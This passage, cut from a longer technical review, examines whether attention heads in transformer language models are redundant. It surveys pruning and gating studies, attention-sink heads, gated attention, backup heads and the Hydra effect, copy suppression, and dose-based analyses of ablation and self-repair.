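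$$\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{intact}}\big) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

The first term penalizes any increase in prediction error over the intact model, and the second favors closed gates. Each gate is either open or closed, which gives no usable gradient, so the method computes gradients as if the gates varied continuously. It searches for heads that can be removed together, rather than ranking them individually.

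The search closed 729 of GPT-2 XL's gates, or 61%. On Wikipedia text not used in the search, the model's perplexity fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Two Pythia models lost 37 to 39% of their heads and also improved slightly. Removing 729 random heads from GPT-2 XL instead raised perplexity to 147. This is consistent with most heads being surplus, because a random set of that size would include about 60% of whatever heads the model does need.

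Removing a head that does nothing would leave perplexity unchanged. Since perplexity improved, some of the 729 heads must have been making predictions on Wikipedia text worse, though they may well help on other text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the search with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the search closed a different set of gates, 558 in total.

Pruning can remove even whole attention layers. *Hopscotch* (2025) skips up to seven of them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with an average loss below 3%, though it also rescales the outputs of the remaining layers. *GatePrune* (2025) removes 13 of 40 attention layers from a LLaMA model and matches the perplexity of pruning methods that need sample data, but this compares it only with other pruned models, not with the intact one. Heads that attend mostly to the first token may partly explain why these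 layers can be removed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such heads as redundant, whereas *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) describes them as dormant, because retraining can put them to use.

### Heads that help, hinder or make no difference

When a gate stays open, closing it might do harm or might make no difference. Nam and colleagues' causal head gating distinguishes these two cases. They first fitted the gates to a task with the model's weights frozen. From that starting point, they fitted the gates twice more, once with a slight pressure toward open, giving values $G^+$, and once with a slight pressure toward closed, giving $G^-$. The pressure is weak enough to determine a gate's value only when that value has little effect on task performance.

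| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Hinders | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Makes no difference | high | low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

In the four Llama 3 models, 63.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for making no difference to syntax questions, and 64.6% did so for common-sense questions. Only 39.0% did so for mathematics questions, where 52.6% of heads helped.

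The spare heads differed across the ten fits, which weakens the apparent support for the surplus view from the simpler tasks. The "hinders" label was even less stable. In the smallest model, 57.2% of heads hindered syntax in at least one fit, but only 0.2% did so in all ten.

This instability is a reason to be cautious about reports that removing a head improves a model. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed one head at a time in four layers of each of four models and tested each version on 500 competition mathematics problems. Many removals made no difference or raised accuracy. In one example, a small Qwen model specialized for mathematics did 16% better on counting and probability without head 0 of layer 15. But only 38 of the 500 problems belong to that category, so a handful of changed answers is enough to produce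 the gain, and the example is a favorable one picked from many heads tested on the same problems.

In a fairer test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a selector to choose which heads to remove for each new question, one per attempt. On held-out problems, these attempts included a correct answer more often than the same number of samples from the intact model. This suggests that removing different heads leads the model to different solutions, which is useful but doesn't mean that any particular head is harmful. However, removing head 3 of the first layer brought accuracy close to zero in the Qwen models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not investigate why. If most heads are surplus, we would expect importance to be this uneven, but removing heads one at a time can't show how many could be removed together.

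### Predicting one head from others

Heads could also be surplus because they repeat one another. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by predicting each head's keys, queries and values from those of a few other heads in the same or earlier layers, using ordinary linear regression on about 30,000 tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, five other heads accounted for an average of 76% of the variation in a head's keys ($R^2$ = 0.76). In the same model with random weights, predicting one head's keys from another's gave an $R^2$ below 0.05, so the similarity comes from training.

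This finding can be used to save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of space. Predicting them for half of the heads halves the storage. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Intact | Half the heads predicted | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 63.6% | 58.1% | 5.5 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |
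| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.7% | 45.8% | 9.9 |

These losses are large for supposedly redundant heads, and scores on some tasks fell much further. On HumanEval, a programming test, Llama-3.1 8B fell from 58.4% to 39.6% with predictors fitted to programming problems, and to 12.8% with predictors fitted to psychology questions. The 24% of variation that the regression misses evidently affects performance.

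Even perfectly predictable keys would not make a head a duplicate. Suppose the keys of head $t$ are an exact linear function of those of head $r$, so that $k_j^{(t)} = k_j^{(r)} C$ for some matrix $C$. Leaving position encodings aside, the attention score of head $t$ is

$$q_i^{(t)} \cdot k_j^{(t)} = \big(q_i^{(t)} C^{\top}\big) \cdot k_j^{(r)}$$

Head $t$ thus uses the same information about earlier tokens as head $r$, but compares it with a different query, so it can attend to different tokens. It also has its own OV circuit, so it can write a different output even where the two heads attend to the same tokens.

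Values, which determine what a head can pass on, are harder to replace than keys. In Llama-3.1 8B, predicting half of the keys lowered average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.0 points, predicting half of the values lowered it by 4.3, and predicting both lowered it by 6.7. The key matrices within a layer came to overlap during training, while the value matrices stayed almost orthogonal. Heads in a layer seem to share much of the information that determines where they attend, but much less of the information they pass on.

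### What an average score can hide

If a model keeps its score on a benchmark after losing some heads, it doesn't need those heads for that benchmark. This proves the heads redundant only if the benchmark covers everything the model does. When Bick and colleagues replaced all 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B, the retrained model reached 101.4% of the original's average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense, so by those tests every head was surplus. But on tasks that rely on information in the prompt, it reached only 49.2% of the original's score. When it had to find the value listed next to a given key, its accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 99.3% for the original. Keeping ten heads raised its accuracy to 99.0%.

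Heads that look things up in the prompt are easy to miss because many tests don't require any lookup. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence in a long text and asked about it. They scored each head by how often it attended most strongly to the token in the hidden sentence that the model was about to write. They called heads that scored above 0.1 retrieval heads, and these made up about 3 to 6% of the total. Masking the top 50 brought accuracy on the test below 50% in every model, while masking random other heads lowered it much less. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) extends the finding to models that also take images. With inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, masking such heads cut accuracy to 9.1% for hidden text and to zero for hidden images.

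Yet the same heads can appear dispensable or important depending on how the model answers. Wu and colleagues masked the retrieval heads of a Mistral model on knowledge and mathematics questions. Masking had little effect when the model answered directly, but it seriously harmed performance when the model reasoned step by step through the same questions, because it then has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

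The 729 heads that GPT-2 XL could apparently spare also helped it recite web text. The intact model could recite 5,540 passages, meaning that it produced the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. Without those heads, it could recite only 473, a drop of 91.5%. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro consider this an advantage, since recitation can leak private or copyrighted text. But it is a problem for the surplus view, because heads that seemed redundant had contributed to something the model did reliably. The count exaggerates the change, since one wrong token spoils a recitation. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 7% per token would produce the same drop.

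Nam and colleagues showed how selective such damage can be. They fitted gates that preserve a model's ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt but destroy its ability to follow an instruction for the same task. On a task left out of the fitting, turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with an instruction. A test that used only examples would have missed nearly all of this damage. Because the gates were fitted to produce this outcome, ordinary pruning may rarely cause anything so extreme.

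The effect of pruning also depends on what the model is used for. Models that generate text usually tolerate losing attention layers better than losing feed-forward layers. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) finds the reverse in E5-Mistral, which turns documents into vectors for a search engine. Dropping 16 of its attention layers brought search scores close to zero on several datasets.

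### Removing heads together

Even on a single benchmark, heads that can each be removed alone cannot necessarily all be removed together. In the first encoder layer of Michel and colleagues' translation model, the effects of removing each of the 16 heads separately add up to a loss of 0.40 BLEU, but keeping only the best head lowered the score by 1.31. In the second layer, none of the separate removals lowered the score, and their effects add up to a gain of 1.12, yet keeping only the best head lowered the score by 0.16. Most of the separate effects are too small to distinguish from noise, so the sums are only rough guides.

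The 729 GPT-2 XL heads pass this test because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose and removed them as a set. Much of the other evidence for surplus heads does not pass, because it comes from ablating heads individually. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared separate and joint removal of 11 heads that help GPT-2 small complete sentences of the Mary-and-John type. Removing all 11 together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which could not happen if the heads did nothing.

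## Heads that attend to the first token: idle or not?

Some heads may do nothing. The obvious candidates are those that give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A token that receives much attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink, and a head that attends mostly to one is called a sink head. Large models contain so many sink heads that the surplus view would be largely right if all of them were idle.

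### How a head writes almost nothing

A head must attend to at least one token because its attention weights add up to 1, but it can attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.2 and every other token's has length 10. If a head gives 95% of its attention to the first token, that token contributes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and the rest contribute at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the weighted average of the value vectors has a length of at most 0.69. If the head gave the 95% to an ordinary token instead, the length would be at least 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, which is at least 13 times as long.

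The share of attention that a sink receives depends on the length of the text. To receive 95% of the attention in a text of 100 tokens, the first token's attention score must exceed the others, assuming those are all equal, by ln(0.95 × 99 / 0.05), or about 7.5. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same difference gives it only 65%.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its attention scores are still high. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every text that begins with it. The attention sink, the concentration of attention on the first token, appeared even on random tokens. It vanished in Llama and Mistral models when the text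 was one token repeated, because every position then had the same vector as the first.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax head to attend to the first token. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. The value matrix can't shrink ordinary tokens to zero, because the model needs their content at the trigger. At every other position, a one-layer model with a small enough error must therefore give almost all its attention to the contentless first token. The proof depends on the attention weights summing to 1.

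Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

### Measuring inactivity

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways to identify an inactive head. Six are raw scores:

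| Score | A head may be inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | high |
| Average spread (entropy) of attention | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | low |
| Average length of the head's output | low |

The other six divide each score by its average over the heads in the same layer. To test a score, they zeroed every head that passed a threshold and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They rescored the heads for each question, so the set of zeroed heads could vary. By adjusting the threshold, they found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

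That share averaged 4.6% across 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families when they chose heads by attention to the first token. It averaged 12.2% when they used the best of the other eleven scores for each model. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the best score using the same exam. But one score, the average output length relative to the layer, was the best in eight models and among the top three in 13. The difference was largest in the OLMo models. In one of them, the share was 1.5% with first-token attention and 19.5% with output length.

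One reason is that the first token isn't always the sink. OLMo 2 models also use a later token, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second. Another is that attention scores shift with the text. To flag 15% of the heads in an OLMo model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a first-token attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The thresholds for relative output length differed less, at 0.457 and 0.435.

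The 12% figure is therefore the share of heads a model can do without on a typical exam question, not a fixed set of heads that it never needs. The share also varies by test, and averaged 21.4% on PIQA. All these tests require only one prediction per question, so they don't show what happens when a model writes a long answer.

### Pruning sink heads permanently

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 study, does include long answers. It first ablates heads one at a time in three models and finds that ablating heads with high first-token attention barely changes MMLU accuracy. It then ranks heads by this attention and permanently removes the highest-ranked ones without retraining.

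Pruning heads by their first-token attention, at a ratio of 12.5%, lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests only slightly, from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve by writing out the steps, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 26.3% in Gemma-3-4B and from 86.1% to 31.7% in Qwen3-4B, so the removed heads were clearly not idle in general. Two standard pruning methods did even worse on GSM8K, which makes first-token attention a comparatively good guide to which heads to remove.

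The contrast may arise because the study measures each head's attention just as the model begins to answer an MMLU question. A head that attends to the first token at that moment may retrieve numbers or earlier steps when the model writes out a calculation. Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads likewise mattered most when the model reasoned step by step.

### Why sink heads far outnumber idle heads

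In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu classified 57.8% of heads in Pythia 1B, 75.8% in OLMoE and 80.9% in OLMo 1B as sink heads at the end of training. These shares are several times larger than what Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove. The gap narrows under stricter criteria, as figures for two closely related Llama models show.

| Criterion | Model | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
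| Average attention to the first token above 30% (Gu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 99.0% |
| Average attention to the first token above 80% (Barbero and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% |
| Removable on MMLU, chosen by first-token attention (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% |
| Removable on MMLU, chosen by relative output length (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% |

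Xu's criterion is looser still. It requires the first token to receive at least 30 times as much attention as the average other token. In a text of 256 tokens, a head meets this criterion by giving the first token about 11% of its attention. Even if a head gives the first token 80%, its output could reach 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.2 with the value lengths from the example above, more than three times the maximum at 95%.

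An average also doesn't show when a head is active. A head that gives 80% of its attention to the first token may do so evenly, or it may attend entirely to the first token at four positions out of five and to other tokens at the fifth. The apostrophe head does the second. Other heads change their behavior with the kind of text. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many tokens in computer code but only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), many heads in a circuit for an arithmetic task attended to the opening marker, mostly at positions that didn't matter for the task.

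*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) suggests that most heads are idle only part of the time. It examines all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and concludes that every head needs a sink. But apart from the sink, nearly half of the heads attended mainly to distant content, and most of the others to nearby tokens. In the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens made the model perform worse than zeroing the head did. Attention to the sink evidently keeps a head from adding noise when it has nothing useful to add.

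Some sink heads do seem to be idle on a given task. Xu zeroed three heads in Pythia 1B that had once been induction heads and had since become sink heads, and accuracy on the induction test changed by only 0.3 percentage points. But a sink can also carry information. If a head gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to a sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

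$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, used this bound to separate silent sinks from sinks that broadcast, meaning that they send the same substantial vector to many positions. They found both in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. Zeroing the value vector of a silent sink made little difference to the model's final representations of the image, while removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed them.

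Evidence from language models also gives reason for caution about treating sink heads as idle. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that also take sound and video, reports that removing some sink heads improved performance, while removing others with similar scores damaged it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) notes that many of the heads with the largest causal effects, especially early in training, were sink heads. The paper excludes these heads from its analysis to focus on those with interpretable behavior, which could make sinks look less important than they are.

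### Wasted capacity or a useful off switch

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* treats sink heads as places to discard attention that has no better use. On this account, later layers have little left to add to a text's representation, so their heads become redundant. Barbero and colleagues argue that this inactivity is useful. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers makes their vectors hard to tell apart. Attending to the first token lets a head avoid most of this mixing.

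Their argument rests on a bound for how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the start can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

A path from $i$ to $j$ takes one step per layer. Each $\bar{A}$ is the total attention from a layer's heads along that step, plus a term for information that stays in place in the residual stream, and $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. Attention to the sink is unavailable for other steps, so most of the products shrink. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed even though changing a token would alter them.

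Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the opening marker, which also removed the sink. This doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because a model that has always seen the marker may work poorly without it. In small models they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

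Better evidence comes from models trained on texts of different lengths. Longer texts offer more opportunity for mixing, so they should produce more sinks. Models with 120 million parameters formed almost none when trained on 128 tokens at a time and many when trained on longer texts, although all were trained on the same total number of tokens. Sinks were also more common in larger Llama 3.1 models, rising from 46% of heads at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues found this trend only in the Pythia family, but nearly every head in the smaller Llama models already counted as a sink under their 30% threshold, leaving little room for an increase.

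### What gated attention shows

If sinks serve as an off switch, a model with a better switch shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, supplied one. They multiplied each entry of a head's averaged value vector by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

$$\tilde{o}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j\Big) \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

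Here $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. A head can now write nothing, regardless of where it attends. Several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model were trained on 400 billion tokens each.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each entry of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
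| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when the model could silence each head separately for each token. A gate on the value vectors can't do this, because it depends on the token a head attends to, not the token that is attending. A gate that never fell below 0.5 left the sink almost intact. These comparisons strongly support the off-switch account. Models can do without the sink when they have another way to silence heads, and the low average gate values suggest that heads in gated models still write little much of the time.

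The gain in perplexity is weaker evidence that sinks waste capacity. The gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 achieved almost half of the gain without removing the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partial gain to the extra nonlinearity that any gate introduces. In a separate comparison on long texts, a smaller gated model scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and its ungated counterpart scored 79.5%. The gap became large only after they extended both models to 128,000 tokens, where the gated model scored 58.8% and the ungated one 31.7%.

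Giving heads a built-in way to switch off doesn't always eliminate sinks. In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gating removed the silent sinks but increased the number of broadcasting sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, a language model with a learned parameter meant to absorb spare attention. The paper recommends identifying silent sinks by the combination of high attention and a short value vector, wherever they occur in the text.

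## The case that removable heads compensate for one another

Removing sink heads may do little harm because they often write little. But removing a head that writes a great deal can also do little harm if later parts of the model make up for its absence. Ablation measures only the net effect on the output, which is the head's own contribution minus whatever the rest of the model restores. On the compensation view, many heads that look removable do contribute to the output, and removing them one at a time hides their contribution. This compensation differs from the recovery that follows retraining after pruning, because the weights stay fixed and later components respond to their changed input within a single run.

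Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, researchers can directly observe how the remaining components respond to an ablation by comparing what each adds to the right answer's score before and after.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-documented case came from the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence where one of two people starts to give something away, and has to name the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this ability to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. The paper measured performance by the margin between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives tokens before turning them into probabilities. The margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

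Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name. When they removed all three name movers together, the margin fell by only 5%, and other heads were now writing the right name to the output. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name.

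Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find such backups. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the damage from removing each one alone, and a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they instead ranked the heads by how much each one's effect grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

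### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the outputs of whole attention layers with those from other prompts. For each layer they compared a direct effect with a total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large if later layers build on a layer's work.

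In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late feed-forward layers lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

A toy model shows the difference between erasure and takeover. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component to be ablated, which normally has the value $u$, and $f$ is a later component. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels the earlier one and $y$ is always 0. In takeover, $f$ is 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is removed, so $y$ is always $u$. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, so they have the same ablation score even though their outputs differ.

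When a middle layer of Chinchilla was ablated, changes in the attention and feed-forward layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was early. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from feed-forward layers that had stopped lowering the answer's logit.

### A head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can oppose an answer too. Wang and colleagues had found two heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lowered the score of the right name, and they suspected that the model was hedging against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the stronger of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

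1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, because it has just occurred.
2. The head's QK circuit matches this prediction against the words already in the text, so the head attends to "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the score of the word it attends to, which leaves more room for "war".

The weights support this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose scores the OV circuit lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

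Copy suppression produces compensation automatically. The suppressing heads act on the prediction that the name movers copy, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in the Mary-and-John task, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change in later heads. The backup heads accounted for much of the rest, through a different mechanism. They attend more to a name when the name movers are not already copying it, and because they raise the score of whatever they attend to, their contribution grows.

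Suppressing heads even compensate for each other. When head 7 in layer 10 lowers a word's score, it weakens the signal that the second suppressing head, in layer 11, responds to. Ablating the first head therefore makes the second suppress more.

### Single heads on ordinary text

By 2024 the evidence came from two tasks and a few models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and ran them on general text. They defined self-repair as

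$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. This repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still did some damage. It was also very noisy. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, where the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all this, and they identified two.

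Normalization requires no response from any other component. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that measures its size. A head that helps to predict the correct token usually writes in a direction that other components also write in, so removing it shrinks the stream. Dividing by the new, smaller number $S'$ then enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

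Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

The other mechanism involves neurons, the units that make up a feed-forward layer. Each neuron adds varying amounts of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Some neurons lower the score that an earlier head has raised, and lower it less when that head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the responsive neurons changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more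 than 16% of the tokens examined.

Models seem not to compensate for the loss of some heads. Rushing and Nanda had the impression, though they did not test it systematically, that this is true of previous-token and induction heads. Xu's ablations of groups of heads support this for induction heads, since removing three or four of them nearly eliminated the ability to copy a random pair.

### The dose law

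All these studies compared an intact model with an ablated one. You can't tell from only those two points whether a component switches on when another fails or was opposing it in proportion all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore varied the signal's strength in steps.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact claimed. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

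$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

and called $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the margin, by giving that component its value from the partner statement at the matching dose and recording how far the margin fell. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

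$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core's signal is absent, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A component with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, and one with positive $\gamma$ is a relay, because it passes the signal on.

A counterweight can hide a head's importance. In an invented example, a head contributes 4 to the margin at full strength, and a counterweight has own = 0.5 and $\gamma = -2$.

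| Dose | Head | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ (intact) | 4 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 2.5 |
| $\lambda = 0$ (signal removed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the head's signal lowers the total by 2, not 4. That counts as 2 units of self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's formula, even though no component has switched on and $\gamma$ stays at −2. The example also complicates the evidence from joint removal, because removing both can lower the total by more than the separate effects suggest even when no backup component exists. Deleting the counterweight alone raises the total by 1.5, removing the head's signal alone lowers it by 2, and doing both lowers it by 2.5.

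Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 at $\lambda = -1$. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at one half and minus one half, where it explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The trained weights also roughly indicated the size of $\gamma$. Components that read in the directions the core writes tended to have steeper slopes.

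Ahmad and colleagues then returned to the GPT-2 small circuit and varied the signal from two of the name movers. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they can respond. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, including five that earlier work had labeled as backups. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The third, the weaker suppressing head, had a curved response, which became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled the stronger one.

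The tests are narrow, covering only true-or-false verdicts and one name-completion task, each measured at a single token. Of the 68 components, 49 were neurons, and most of the others were small parts of heads with much weaker responses. Ahmad and colleagues chose candidate components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about other components. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond full reversal.

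The count of 68 also comes from a test for a nonzero slope, which doesn't test whether the relationship is a straight line. A slightly curved fit to the measured doses predicted the responses at the held-out doses better than a straight line did. The experiments therefore show that the response changes smoothly with dose, which is evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't show that it is linear.

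### Why zero is not neutral

On the dose scale, every ablation method is a choice of $\lambda$. Setting the activation to a value $v$ gives

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The midpoint is 2, and $\Delta$ is −2 for a true statement and +2 for a false one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
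|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Average of both kinds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Value from a false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the neuron's signal on a true statement, a change too large for the law to apply, and doubles the normal signal on a false one. It therefore pushes the model toward "false" every time, even though the researcher wants only to remove the information. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is neutral here, while resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which statement supplies the value.

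In real models, even mean ablation is neutral only on average. For both name movers that Ahmad and colleagues varied in GPT-2 small, the median dose under mean ablation was close to 0, but for one of them, 40% of sentence pairs received a dose below −1 or above 1. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found may therefore come from unintended variation in dose from token to token.

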